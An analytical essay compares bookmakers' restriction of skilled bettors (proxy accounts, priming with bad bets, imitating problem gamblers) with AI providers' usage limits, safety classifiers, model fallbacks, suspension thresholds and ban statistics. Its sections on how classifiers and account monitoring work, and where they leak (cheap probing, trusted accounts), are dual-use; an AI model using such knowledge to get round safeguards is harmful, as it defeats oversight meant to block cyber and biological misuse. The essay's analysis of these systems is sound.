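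In the United States, the rules on betting through someone else vary by state. A Massachusetts Gaming Commission regulation bars athletes, their agents, referees, and team and league officials from betting through "a proxy or agent". This rule protects the integrity of the sport more than it protects bookmakers from sharp bettors. For ordinary customers, the immediate obstacle is the bookmakers' own terms. According to Yardbarker, mobile bookmakers forbid customers to let anyone else bet with their accounts, and a person who lends an account takes on much of the risk.

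### Several accounts

A bettor with accounts at ten bookmakers shows each one only part of their betting, but this is not in itself a disguise. Opening a second account with the same bookmaker conceals the connection between two sets of bets. Solomon opened bank accounts under pseudonyms and bet in cash, which made it hard for bookmakers to recognise him as a persistent winner. Online bookmakers' identity checks make invented names harder to use, so someone who wants many accounts today will usually need many real people to hold them.

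Betting through other people's accounts can take a lot of work. In an interview with Sharp (2023), Walters says that at his peak he had 1,600 accounts around the world and bet $1 billion a year, which would average $625,000 per account a year. Someone has to recruit the account holders, fund them, tell them what to bet and collect the winnings.

Extra accounts can increase the stake on each bet or slow down detection, but doing both is hard. Suppose a sharp bettor has ten accounts with one bookmaker and finds 100 good bets. Placing every bet through all ten accounts multiplies the money staked by ten, but each account has a record of 100 good bets, which is as easy to spot as if the bettor had only one account. If the bettor instead places ten different bets through each account, the shorter records are harder to spot, but each bet is limited to what one account can stake.

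Suppose a bettor splits 100 bets evenly across ten accounts, and the bets' closing-line value averages 3% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A typical account's average is then less than one standard error above zero, but the average across all 100 bets is three standard errors above it. Splitting the bets therefore hides the bettor's skill only until the bookmaker has a reason to examine the accounts together.

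The timing of bets can provide that reason. Adam Levitan, whose firm sells betting tips, told Edelstein that his subscribers once had 10, 20 or sometimes 30 seconds before the odds moved, and now usually have 10 at most. Accounts that want the same odds must therefore bet at almost the same time, as a syndicate's members do. An account that waits is harder to link to the rest but may get much worse odds.

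### Priming

Bettors can conceal their skill by priming an account, which means placing deliberately bad bets at first. The account can be a proxy's or a new one in the bettor's own name, and the bettor loses money on the bad bets. Rose-Berman told Yardbarker that most of the winning bettors he knows do this for at least the first week or two. Some ask a friend who bets for fun to share his football picks, then copy them exactly.

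Poor bets vary in price. The friend who introduced Rose-Berman to priming suggested staking $100 to win $5,100 if three baseball stars all hit home runs. Such a bet is a parlay, or accumulator, and it pays only if every part of it wins. The bookmaker's margin is usually charged on each part. If the margin is 5% and the three results are independent, the expected loss is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

A parlay like this makes the customer look like a recreational bettor, but it costs almost three times as much per dollar as a single bet.

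Professionals disagree about what to do once the account looks harmless. Some favour what Rose-Berman calls a "slow burn", mixing poor bets with good ones so that the account lasts longer. Others prefer "smash and grab", placing good bets as fast as they can because they expect the first few to expose them anyway. If a good bet earns $15 on average and each one is accompanied by a poor bet of $100 at a 5% margin, the poor bet loses $5 on average and reduces the gain to $10. The slow burn then pays only if the account survives for at least 50% more good bets than it would under smash and grab.

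Mixing in poor bets can fool a bookmaker that looks only at a simple average. If a bettor places five good bets with a closing-line value of 3%, measured against closing odds with the margin removed, and three poor ones at −5%, the average is zero. But if the stakes are equal and the closing odds are accurate, the expected profit is also zero, so the bettor has to stake more on the good bets to make money. With $500 on each good bet and $100 on each poor one, the expected profit is $60, but the average weighted by stake is 2.1%, which a bookmaker can calculate as easily as the simple average.

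A primed account that makes money against accurate closing odds will therefore leave a trace, although luck may hide it for a while. Priming mainly delays detection, which could be valuable on an account with high limits. Walker, speaking as a bookmaker, said that a few poor parlays might persuade him to wait before deciding that a customer was sharp.

### Looking like a problem gambler

Besides making poor bets, some bettors copy the behaviour of people who can't stop gambling. Rose-Berman, who says he has talked to over 100 professional bettors, asked nearly a dozen experts about the signs of problem gambling. He reports in How Gambling Works that professionals have adopted every sign the experts listed, including chasing losses, making many deposits and checking scores at all hours.

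One bettor has a program that logs in to his accounts between 2 and 4 every morning. Another requests withdrawals and then reverses them, as if unable to resist betting the money. A third believes that signing up for deposit limits and later removing them keeps an account's betting limits high, because bookmakers assume that no sharp bettor would use deposit limits. Rose-Berman advises against this, and recommends deposit limits to people who think they may have a gambling problem.

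The imitation conceals the bettor's motive, and it is much cheaper than priming because logging in costs nothing. It is also less common. Rose-Berman told Yardbarker that tricks like the nightly program are "more idiosyncratic" than bad bets, and that bettors hold all sorts of beliefs about what works. Bettors' use of a trick is evidence of what they believe about bookmakers, but it doesn't show that the trick works.

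Rose-Berman's original article accuses bookmakers of targeting customers who show signs of problem gambling. In a later note, he stands by the text but says he would now make it clearer that he believes most bookmakers do not intentionally target addicts. They target customers they expect to lose a lot, and expected losses are highly correlated with addiction but not identical to it.

That distinction affects how well the disguise should work. If a bookmaker were looking for addiction, logging in at 3 a.m. would directly help the disguise. If it is estimating losses, the login helps only to the extent that people who log in at night tend to lose more, and a few dozen bets will soon be better evidence than the time of day. Rose-Berman supports the second view in his note, writing that nightly logins "may or may not" help a customer get into a VIP programme, but that placing bad bets definitely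 will. The imitation probably helps most on an account with few bets, where the bookmaker has little other evidence. Even when it doesn't help the bettor, it can make customers who need help harder to recognise.

### What a disguise is worth

Whether hiding pays depends on how much more the bettor can stake, how long the account lasts, and what the disguise costs. A simple version of the sum is

net gain = (1 − c) × extra stake × edge × n − margin × B

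Here c is the proxy's share of the profit, n is the number of good bets the account can place before the bookmaker restricts it, and B is the total staked on poor bets. The extra stake is the normal maximum minus what the restricted bettor can still stake.

The table compares three equally skilled bettors, each with an edge of 3% and a stake factor of 0.02. Each borrows an account that lasts for 100 good bets and splits profits and losses equally with its owner. The first two also stake $3,000 on poor bets at a 5% margin as cover. The third, a syndicate, doesn't need to, because it borrows the account of a heavy gambler whose own bets provide cover. The figures are illustrative.

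| | Amateur, major markets | Amateur, minor markets | Syndicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal maximum bet | $500 | $100 | $20,000 |
| Extra stake per bet | $490 | $98 | $19,600 |
| Expected profit on 100 bets | $1,470 | $294 | $58,800 |
| Proxy's half | $735 | $147 | $29,400 |
| Cost of poor bets | $150 | $150 | none |
| Net gain | $585 | −$3 | $29,400 |

The amateur who specialises in minor markets has no financial reason to continue. The amateur in major markets can expect to make $585, but with bets at even odds would still have about a 40% chance of losing money overall. If the bookmaker identifies the account from its closing-line value after 44 good bets, this amateur's expected gain falls to about $173. Replacing the poor single bets with three-part parlays would raise their cost from $150 to about $428 and turn the expected gain into an expected loss of about $104. The syndicate would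 still expect to make almost $13,000 from its one account.

The table leaves out the cost of finding good bets. A statistical model costs about the same to build whether its owner bets through one account or a thousand, so a syndicate can spread the expense over more accounts than an amateur can. It can also keep betting through losses until luck evens out. Proxy betting takes capital as well as skill. Solomon had agreed to keep £20,000 with Spence at the start of each week, and Walters and Mickelson settled up only when their winnings or losses reached $3 million.

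Restriction therefore tends to remove skilled amateurs who work alone, especially those who bet on minor events, and to leave organised bettors with money and contacts. This follows from the calculation and fits the known cases, but no one has counted the amateurs who gave up. Some may keep betting because they enjoy it, or because a spouse or friend will lend them an account for free. With no proxy's share to pay, the amateur in major markets would expect to make $1,320.

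The most valuable accounts to borrow belong to heavy losers with raised limits. Bill Krackomberger, a well-known professional bettor in Las Vegas, told Yardbarker that he would rather share such a person's account and split the proceeds than place bad bets himself. But he has trouble finding partners, because people who own big businesses are used to giving orders and don't like being told what to bet.

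## What restricting skilled bettors does to the bookmaker's information

Cutting a customer's stakes limits the bookmaker's losses, but it also reduces what the bookmaker can learn. If the customer stops betting, the bookmaker cannot check whether the restriction was right. Other customers may bet badly on purpose or imitate people with gambling problems, which makes the bookmaker's records misleading. The bookmaker may also miss bets that would have shown its odds were wrong.

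### Mistakes that stay hidden

A lender that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses this example to explain selective labels, which are outcomes that a decision-maker sees only after deciding one way. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same difficulty with bail, where nobody learns whether a defendant jailed until trial would have turned up in court. A lender eventually sees the default when it approves a bad applicant but never learns that it turned away a good one, so someone who learns only from visible mistakes will tend to become stricter.

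A bookmaker is in a better position than a lender, because the match takes place whether or not it accepts the bet. If a customer asks to stake $50 at odds of 2.10 and the bookmaker takes only $1, it can still compare 2.10 with the closing odds. It loses this information when the customer stops asking, either because it has closed the account or because a $1 bet isn't worth the trouble. This may be one reason most stake factors in Massachusetts did not change for six months. Some limited customers had clearly kept betting, though, since their closing-line value changed.

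Customers who stop betting after a stake cut also drop out of the statistics. FanDuel has said that only 0.043% of wagers in Massachusetts were at the maximum limit (Edelstein, 2025, *The Better You Bet, The Sooner You're Gone*). Those customers place no wagers, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people the limits affect.

Suppose a bookmaker has 10,000 customers, of whom 1% are skilled. Its test flags 80% of the skilled bettors and 1% of everyone else, so it flags 80 skilled bettors and 99 others, and about 45% of the flagged customers are skilled. The bookmaker cuts the stakes of all 179, then judges the test by those who keep betting. If 60 of the skilled bettors and 33 of the others leave, only 23% of the flagged customers who remain are skilled, and the test looks worse than it is. The test looks better than it is if 20 skilled bettors and 66 others leave, because the share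 is then 65%.

Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of diagnostic accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the definitive test. A bookmaker could avoid the bias by restoring normal limits to a random sample of restricted customers. The experiment might pay for itself. If every customer in the sample staked the same amount, the bookmaker would win more from the harmless customers, who lose 5%, than it would lose to the sharp ones, who have a 3% edge. It would lose money only if the sharp bettors staked more than about twice as much as the others, which they may well do.

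### Customers who adapt to the test

If a school admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, parents will soon start buying books. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues used a similar example in a 2016 paper on strategic classification, the problem of classifying people who change their behaviour to get a better result. In their model, an institution announces a rule, and each person then decides whether passing is worth the effort of changing. The institution does best if it anticipates this and considers how hard each sign it relies on is to fake.

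For a bookmaker, this favours using stake-weighted closing-line value rather than nightly logins, which cost nothing to fake. But bookmakers, unlike the institution in the model, keep their rules secret, so bettors have to guess what will work.

Priming can still do a lot of damage to a test that it fools. Here is the earlier example again, on the assumption that priming halves the catch rate:

| | No priming | Priming |
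|---|---|---|
| Sharp bettors flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Other customers flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Sharp share of flagged customers | 45% | 29% |
| Sharp bettors missed | 20 | 60 |

The bookmaker flags as many harmless customers as before, but it catches half as many sharp bettors and leaves three times as many with normal limits. It could make the test stricter to catch the sharp bettors who disguise themselves. If catching 80 sharp bettors again meant flagging 3% of the other customers, it would restrict 297 harmless people, and only 21% of the flagged customers would be sharp.

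The halving is an assumption, and probably too pessimistic for a bookmaker that weights closing-line value by stake, because priming then mostly delays detection. The bookmaker can also learn from the sharp bettors it missed, since they go on to win at full stakes. It can then adjust the test, and the bettors can adjust their disguise in response.

It has no such help with the 99 harmless customers. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this combination, in which people respond to a model and the decision-maker sees outcomes only for those it accepts. The paper calls learning from the accepted group alone the "naive solution". A bookmaker that did this would update its test using only customers who had already passed it, including some skilled bettors in disguise.

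### False signs of addiction

British bookmakers must look for signs that a customer is vulnerable to harm and take what the Gambling Commission calls "appropriate and timely action". Skilled bettors who imitate problem gamblers cause false alarms. Rufus Peabody, a podcast host quoted in How Gambling Works, thinks looking like a problem gambler is the best way to keep an account open at American bookmakers.

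There are probably too few imitators to make a harm detector much less accurate across all customers. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 customers have a gambling problem, and the detector flags 60% of them and 5% of everyone else. It flags 180 people who need help and 485 who don't, so 27% of its alarms are correct. If 50 of the 100 sharp bettors then learn to set it off, that share falls to about 25%. The effect could be worse among customers with high limits, because successful imitators would be concentrated there. Staff who know about the trick might also dismiss a real addict as a professional in disguise. But the evidence is bettors' own accounts of what they do, and none of it shows that a detector has missed someone because of imitators.

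Bettors have a reason to imitate addicts only if bookmakers treat apparent addicts well. In How Gambling Works, Rose-Berman reports that customers who take a voluntary break often get a bonus offer when they return. He wants regulators to specify which signs should trigger a check and what the bookmaker must then do. Such a rule would also make imitating addicts less attractive, because a skilled bettor who logged in at 3 a.m. every night to look addicted would get a call from staff and perhaps a limit on deposits.

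A regulator can also stop the behaviour that bettors imitate. In 2021 Britain banned operators from letting customers cancel withdrawals because evidence linked cancelling to greater harm, according to the Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* (2025). The American professional who requests withdrawals and then reverses them could not do so with a licensed British bookmaker.

### The information in a sharp bet

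A sharp bettor's choice of bet is evidence about the match. The economist Albert Kyle published the standard model of how such evidence gets into prices in 1985, for financial markets. One trader knows what an asset is worth. Other traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price at which everyone trades. The market maker sees only the net order, meaning all purchases minus all sales, and cannot tell who placed which part. A large net purchase probably includes some informed buying, so the market maker raises the price in proportion:

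price = starting price + λ × net order

λ = uncertainty about the value / (2 × usual size of the uninformed net order)

Both quantities in the second formula are standard deviations. If they are $10 and 1,000 shares, λ is half a cent per share. A trader who knows that the asset is worth $10 more than the starting price will buy 1,000 shares. This raises the price by $5 on average and leaves the trader an expected profit of $5 a share, or $5,000. Buying more would raise the price enough to reduce the total expected profit. The uninformed traders bear the loss, and the market maker breaks even.

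The informed trader hides among the others, but the net order still removes half of the market maker's uncertainty about the value, measured as variance. Adding uninformed traders doesn't change that fraction, because the informed trader uses the extra cover to place larger orders.

A cap on orders does change how much the net order reveals. If the informed trader could place only 2% of the order above, the net order would remove about 0.04% of the uncertainty. A bookmaker that cut a skilled bettor's stakes and looked only at total betting would learn almost nothing from that person.

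Bookmakers know which account each bet comes from. A bookmaker that has identified a skilled bettor may learn nearly as much from a $1 bet as from a $50 one, provided the bettor still places it. The smaller bet is less trustworthy, though, because the bettor risks only $1 to mislead the bookmaker. If the same person bets through a proxy, the bookmaker receives a full-sized bet but attributes it to a recreational customer and may not change its odds.

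*Online Learning in Betting Markets* (Zhu, Soen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a bookmaker cannot both maximise its profit and use its odds to find out what customers believe. Suppose a bookmaker thinks a team has a 50% chance of winning, while its customers all think 60%. It charges no margin and offers odds that imply 55%. Customers who stake to maximise the long-run growth of their money would bet 11% of it, and the bookmaker would expect to keep 9% of those stakes. If it moved the odds to match its customers' belief, they would not bet and it would make nothing.

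Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that a bookmaker's estimate is at least as accurate as that of its most competent customer. If this were true of every bet, bookmakers would have little to learn from sharp bettors and little reason to restrict them. The claim is more plausible for big football matches than for obscure tournaments. A bookmaker that does need the information can often get it by watching the odds of competitors that accept sharp bets.

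Outsiders cannot easily measure how much informed money bookmakers take. A method based on the economist Hyun-Song Shin's work estimates from the odds that 3% to 6% of the money bet on tennis and European soccer comes from people who know more than the bookmaker. *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* (Whelan, 2024) shows why these estimates are unreliable. The method assumes that bookmakers make no profit on bets, but the bookmaking group Flutter kept 11.8% of the money bet with its British and Irish sportsbooks in 2023. Because of this assumption, the method treats the bookmaker's margin as compensation for losses to insiders. For an even match with odds of 1.9 on each player, it would produce an estimate of 5.3% insider money even if there were none.

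### Where restricted bettors go

Some restricted bettors may turn to unlicensed operators. Licensed bookmakers in Britain must report suspicious bets to the Gambling Commission, but unlicensed ones have no such duty, so match-fixing investigators are likely to see less of the betting there. Proxies cause a similar problem within the licensed market, because an investigator who examines a suspicious bet finds the proxy's name on the account rather than the bettor's.

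The most direct evidence on motives comes from a December 2024 survey of 2,046 online gamblers by the Gambling Commission and Yonder Consulting. The researchers identified 117 of them as recent users of illegal sites, either because they said so or because of signs such as cryptocurrency deposits. Of these, 12% put avoiding bans or account restrictions among their top three reasons for choosing a site, compared with 3% of the whole sample. More of them mentioned products unavailable in Britain (16%) or high returns (15%).

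The 12% amounts to about 14 people, and with a group this small the true share could easily be anywhere from 6% to 18%. The question also didn't cover why an operator had imposed the ban. Some of the 14 may have won too much, while others may have abused bonuses or worried the bookmaker by losing too much. 3% of the whole sample is about 60 people, so most of those who wanted to avoid restrictions showed no sign of recent illegal gambling. They may have tried another licensed bookmaker instead.

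Many more bettors seem to threaten to leave than actually leave. A third of respondents to one Racing Post survey said they would use the black market, or consider it, if they couldn't bet what they wanted with regulated bookmakers, but only 3.6% had used it in the past year. In the 2023 and 2025 editions, between a quarter and a third of respondents reported a restriction in the past year. If the samples are comparable and people answered honestly, at most about one restricted bettor in seven had used the black market, even if everyone who used it had been restricted.

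In the Gambling Commission's newer research, the people who pay illegal operators don't look much like expelled sharp bettors. *Gambling Commission Open Banking Study Tracks Illegal Gambling* (Tupikova, 2026) reports 3,426 payments to illegal operators in the bank data of people who consented to the study. According to *UKGC Study* (2026), 91% of those who paid illegal operators repeatedly also used licensed ones. On a standard problem-gambling screen, 45% scored 8 or more, a level that indicates harm and possible loss of control. Another of the regulator's studies, described in *Gambling Commission* (2026), identified two key factors that push people towards illegal operators: wariness of data checks, and searches for sites outside GamStop, the national self-exclusion scheme.

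Use of illegal sites appears to be low. The regulator's first baseline, a survey figure published in November 2026, is 1% (Halvorsen, 2026, in *UKGC*). If 12% of those users were avoiding restrictions, they would make up roughly one in 800 of the people surveyed. That is a tiny share of gamblers, but it could be a sizeable share of sharp bettors, who are also rare.

Traffic to illegal sites has not grown persistently either, according to the Gambling Commission. The estimate is uncertain because many people reach these sites through virtual private networks (VPNs), which conceal their location. The regulator had added 30% to its figures to allow for this, but VPN use then jumped after Britain's Online Safety Act and settled about 40% above its old level, SBC News (2026) reports. The lack of growth is some evidence that restricted bettors have not moved to illegal sites in large numbers, but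 a few thousand skilled bettors would be hard to detect in hundreds of millions of minutes of traffic.

Regulus (2024), in a report on the website of the bookmaking group Entain, argues that making licensed gambling more troublesome for customers "clearly" causes black markets. The report is about trouble caused by regulation, but its argument should also apply to some extent to bookmakers' own stake limits. A customer limited by one firm, however, can try another licensed firm before turning to the black market, while switching firms doesn't avoid a regulation that applies to all of them.

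None of this shows that commercial restrictions cause people to bet illegally. The Gambling Commission says it needs further research to separate the possible causes. Bank data could help if researchers knew when bookmakers cut each restricted customer's stake limit. They could then check whether these customers' payments to illegal operators rose more after the cut than those of similar customers whose limits were not cut.

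### Why bookmakers restrict anyway

Bookmakers can reply that the information they lose is worth less than the money they save. Suppose each sharp bettor in the example stakes $10,000 a year with a 3% edge, and each harmless customer the test flags stakes $2,000 and loses 5%. A stake factor of 0.02 saves the bookmaker $294 on a sharp bettor and costs it $98 on a harmless customer. Without priming, the bookmaker gains about $13,800 a year from restricting all 179 flagged customers.

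If priming halves the catch rate, most of the gain disappears, leaving about $2,100. The bookmaker recovers some of this loss from the priming bets themselves, whereas a school gets nothing comparable from parents who buy books to impress it. If the 40 extra sharp bettors who go undetected each lose $150 on priming, the bookmaker collects another $6,000.

Restriction also protects a bookmaker against rare, very large losses. The syndicate in the earlier example could expect to win $58,800 through one borrowed account. Wrongly restricting 600 harmless customers, at $98 each, would cost the bookmaker the same amount. When one mistake is so much more expensive than the other, it makes sense for the bookmaker to act on weak evidence and spend little on checking.

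Bookmakers have restricted customers for years, and Racing Post's readers report more restrictions than they used to. Firms would presumably have stopped if the practice were obviously losing them money, but they may not know what it costs them, since a bookmaker that never restores anyone's limits doesn't find out how many harmless customers it has turned away. It would also be hard for one firm to stop alone, because it would attract all the skilled bettors at once if its competitors kept restricting them. The practice could therefore persist even if every firm would be better off without it.

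Bookmakers' calculations also leave out harm to others, such as problem gamblers whom staff mistake for professionals and sports whose investigators cannot trace suspicious bets. A regulator could take that harm into account, but according to Wiggin, the Gambling Commission has no stated plans to eliminate commercial restrictions.

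## Whom AI providers restrict, and how

Bookmakers restrict customers to protect their profits. AI providers sometimes do the same, but they also restrict people who may be copying their models or planning something dangerous. Lessons from betting apply better to some of these motives than to others. A customer who costs the provider money can usually resolve the problem by paying more, but payment doesn't resolve the concern about someone who wants help with a pathogen.

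### Heavy users of flat-price plans

The closest match to a sharp bettor is a subscriber who uses more computing power than the subscription fee covers, by a wide margin. Anthropic sells Claude to individuals at a flat monthly price of up to $200, but each answer adds to its costs. By mid-2025, some subscribers were running Claude Code, its programming tool, day and night. In response, Anthropic added weekly limits to the existing ones, which reset every five hours, and estimated that the new limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Anthropic said in the announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan".

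If that means $20,000 at the prices Anthropic charges API customers, this one user's consumption was worth what 100 subscribers on the same plan pay in a month. Anthropic presumably lost less than that, since its API prices should include some profit. VentureBeat reported that developers complained the limits punished many people for the actions of a few. Anthropic also blamed customers who shared their accounts or resold access. Ten people who share an account look much like one very heavy user, but a usage limit restrains both, so the provider doesn't have to tell them apart.

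AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, made the problem worse. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-price plans with outside agent tools such as OpenClaw. The Next Web (2026) put the cost of running one OpenClaw agent for a full day at $1,000 to $5,000 in API prices. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying that Anthropic's subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". People could still connect Claude to OpenClaw if they paid for what they used.

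Usage limits also depend on the provider's computing power. In May 2026 Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits after it agreed to use a SpaceX data centre, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. It also temporarily raised the weekly limits by 50%. From September it replaced that with a permanent increase of 25% over the old standard, which gave subscribers 17% less than they had become used to (1.25/1.5 = 0.83). The software developer Manton Reece had to read the announcement of the September change several times to work out that it was bad news (Reece (2026) quotes it in full). Stake factors don't vary with capacity, because accepting a bet costs a bookmaker almost nothing apart from the risk of losing it.

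Subscribers who reach a limit can buy usage credits and continue at pay-as-you-go prices, as Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains. At those prices, a heavy user is a good customer. A bookmaker could similarly offer sharp bettors worse odds, but odds bad enough to remove their edge would also remove their reason to bet. A programmer, however, may still find Claude worth the full price. Restricted heavy users therefore have a legitimate way to continue that restricted bettors mostly lack, though they also have a motive to avoid paying for it.

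These limits are usually the same for everyone on a plan. Anthropic made an exception in October 2026, when it renamed its $200 plan Ultra and removed the five-hour limit only for verified accounts. *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that newer accounts may still have the limit until Anthropic verifies them, a measure aimed at fraud and abuse. Verification is automatic and based on account history and payment record, according to *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026). Two customers who pay the same price can therefore get different limits because of what the provider infers about them, as two bettors can. Unlike a sharp bettor, whose record leads to tighter limits, an Ultra subscriber benefits from a long record.

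### Rivals and dangerous uses

Anthropic would prefer not to sell to a company that wants to copy Claude, even though the company may be willing to pay the full API price and Anthropic would make money on each answer. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic justified its measures against distillation by pointing to large-scale attempts to train competing models in authoritarian countries, which could release them without safeguards. That is a safety argument, but the measures also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and someone whose request Anthropic blocks cannot tell which motive mattered more.

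Anthropic also restricts a narrow set of requests about building frontier models (the most advanced AI models), including requests about the infrastructure for training a model on many machines at once and about the design of AI chips. The company first planned to weaken its answers to such requests without telling users, but dropped the secrecy after protests, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

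Cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud mostly harm people who have no contract with the provider, so no price that a customer pays for access would make up for the damage. The restrictions therefore depend on what the model can do, and become stricter as models improve. Anthropic considers Claude Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long biological research tasks, so it lets Opus 5 answer biology questions under much the same safeguards as the older Opus 4.8. The more capable Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. A virologist could therefore ask the same question and get an answer from Opus 5 but a fallback from Opus 5.5.

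### From a request to a fallback

Every request to these models first goes through safety classifiers. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic describes them as Claude models that it has instructed or specially trained to detect particular violations. Several can run at once, each detecting a different kind of harm. They check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text that the user never typed can trigger a fallback.

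To build its biology classifier, Anthropic writes what it calls a constitution, a set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. It produces training examples from these rules, trains the classifier on them, and tests the result. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes the classifier less likely to miss a dangerous request. It also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards, because a request that barely gets past the classifier is still likely to be harmless. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

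What happens to a flagged request depends on the subject and the model. Two help pages, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, give these rules:

| Subject of the request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5 and 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | falls back to Opus 4.8 | falls back to Opus 4.8 | falls back to Opus 4.8 |
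| Dual-use biology | no fallback | falls back to Opus 5 | falls back to Opus 5 |
| Building frontier models | no fallback | falls back to Opus 5 | falls back to an Opus model |
| Distillation | blocked | blocked | falls back to an Opus model |

"Dual-use" describes work that could be beneficial or harmful, such as virology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company kept the same arrangement in the two main areas for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests.

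The cybersecurity rules distinguish between tasks as well as subjects. Opus 5 will search a program's source code for weaknesses, but a request to search the finished program without its source code may fall back. This is a rough test of purpose, since a program's developers have its source code and attackers often don't. But many honest security researchers also study products whose source code they can't get, so their requests may fall back too.

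After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the flagged request is still part of the conversation. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also refuse. API customers have to set up fallbacks themselves. Otherwise, when a request is flagged, their software gets a signal that the model has stopped instead of an answer.

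Anthropic charges customers for requests about biology, distillation or building frontier models even when a classifier stops them before the answer begins. It says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at that stage, and says the categories it charges for had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Its cybersecurity classifiers therefore presumably wrongly flag requests more often, but it publishes no rate for either group.

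The charge is small if the prompts are short. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. If an attacker tries 500 variations of a 2,000-token prompt and the classifier blocks them all, the million tokens cost $10, which would hardly discourage a serious attacker. A biologist who attaches 100,000 tokens of documents pays up to $1 each time a classifier wrongly blocks the request.

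### From flags to a suspended account

Providers also look at how flags accumulate. OpenAI's current cybersecurity rules cover models that it rates High or Critical for hacking ability, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber (High) and GPT-6 Cyber (Critical). OpenAI monitors each customer's traffic for suspicious activity and may suspend access to the model if that activity passes certain thresholds. The customer's software then receives an error message.

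According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can suspend a single end user, after warnings and a staff review, if the customer labels each user with a safety identifier. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access to the model. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer, presumably because it has less history to examine. The suspension appears to last seven days, and a customer who needs access sooner can appeal to OpenAI's support staff.

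OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds, and their effect depends heavily on whether they are based on the number of flags or on flags as a share of all requests. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000. A homework app that sends 100,000 requests a day would get ten false flags a day, while a person who sends 50 requests a day would get one about every 200 days. A large customer could therefore reach a number-based threshold by chance, while a share-based threshold could miss a single dangerous user among thousands of pupils. Safety identifiers solve both problems, provided the customer uses them properly.

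Anthropic similarly warns users whose prompts appear to break its rules, and can then ban their accounts. For API customers, the warnings depend on violations across the whole account. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold for unusual activity, even when a member's own account is in good standing. Banned users can log in to appeal, delete their accounts or export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

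An account's record may also affect how the classifiers treat its next request. Anthropic says it is considering "a range of account trust signals" so that it blocks fewer legitimate requests, though it doesn't name the signals. Using them is closer to a bookmaker's customer profiling than anything else in the fallback rules. If this works, a trusted customer could get an answer to a request that would get a new customer a fallback. But a trusted account would then be more useful to someone with bad intentions, just as a heavy loser's account is more useful to a sharp bettor.

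### Eleven million bans

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals for bans and appeals. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, and Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the totals:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
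|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and its reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the jump, which may reflect many more users, more accounts created in bulk, or stricter enforcement. It also doesn't publish its total number of accounts, so nobody outside the company can calculate a restriction rate to compare with the 4.31% for British betting accounts.

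The reasons for the bans are also unclear. Anthropic (2025) attributed bans in the first half of 2025 to violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its terms of service and supported regions policy for the next period, so the earlier totals may not be fully comparable. A person who opens an account from an unsupported country may be harmless. At the other extreme, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports about child sexual abuse to the American clearinghouse for such reports in the first half of 2026. Even if each report had led to a separate ban, these would make up about 0.13% of the total. Most bans must have had other causes, but the totals don't show whether those were fraud, hacking or signing up from an unsupported country.

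Anthropic would usually learn of a mistaken ban only if the account's owner complained, so the number of bans it reverses doesn't show how many were mistaken. In the second half of 2025 it reversed 1,700 of 1.45 million bans, or about one in 850. It reversed only bans that someone had appealed, and the owners of more than 96% of banned accounts never did. Some of them knew that they had broken the rules. Others may have opened a new account or moved to another provider because that was quicker.

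The figures for the first half of 2026 are compatible with very different error rates. The 42,000 reversals were 0.37% of all bans. If the accounts that didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those that did, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken. That is probably too high, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. But if 11 million of the banned accounts were fakes that software had created in bulk, and were all banned correctly, the 42,000 reversals would all come from the remaining 400,000 accounts. The error rate among real people would then be at least 10.5%.

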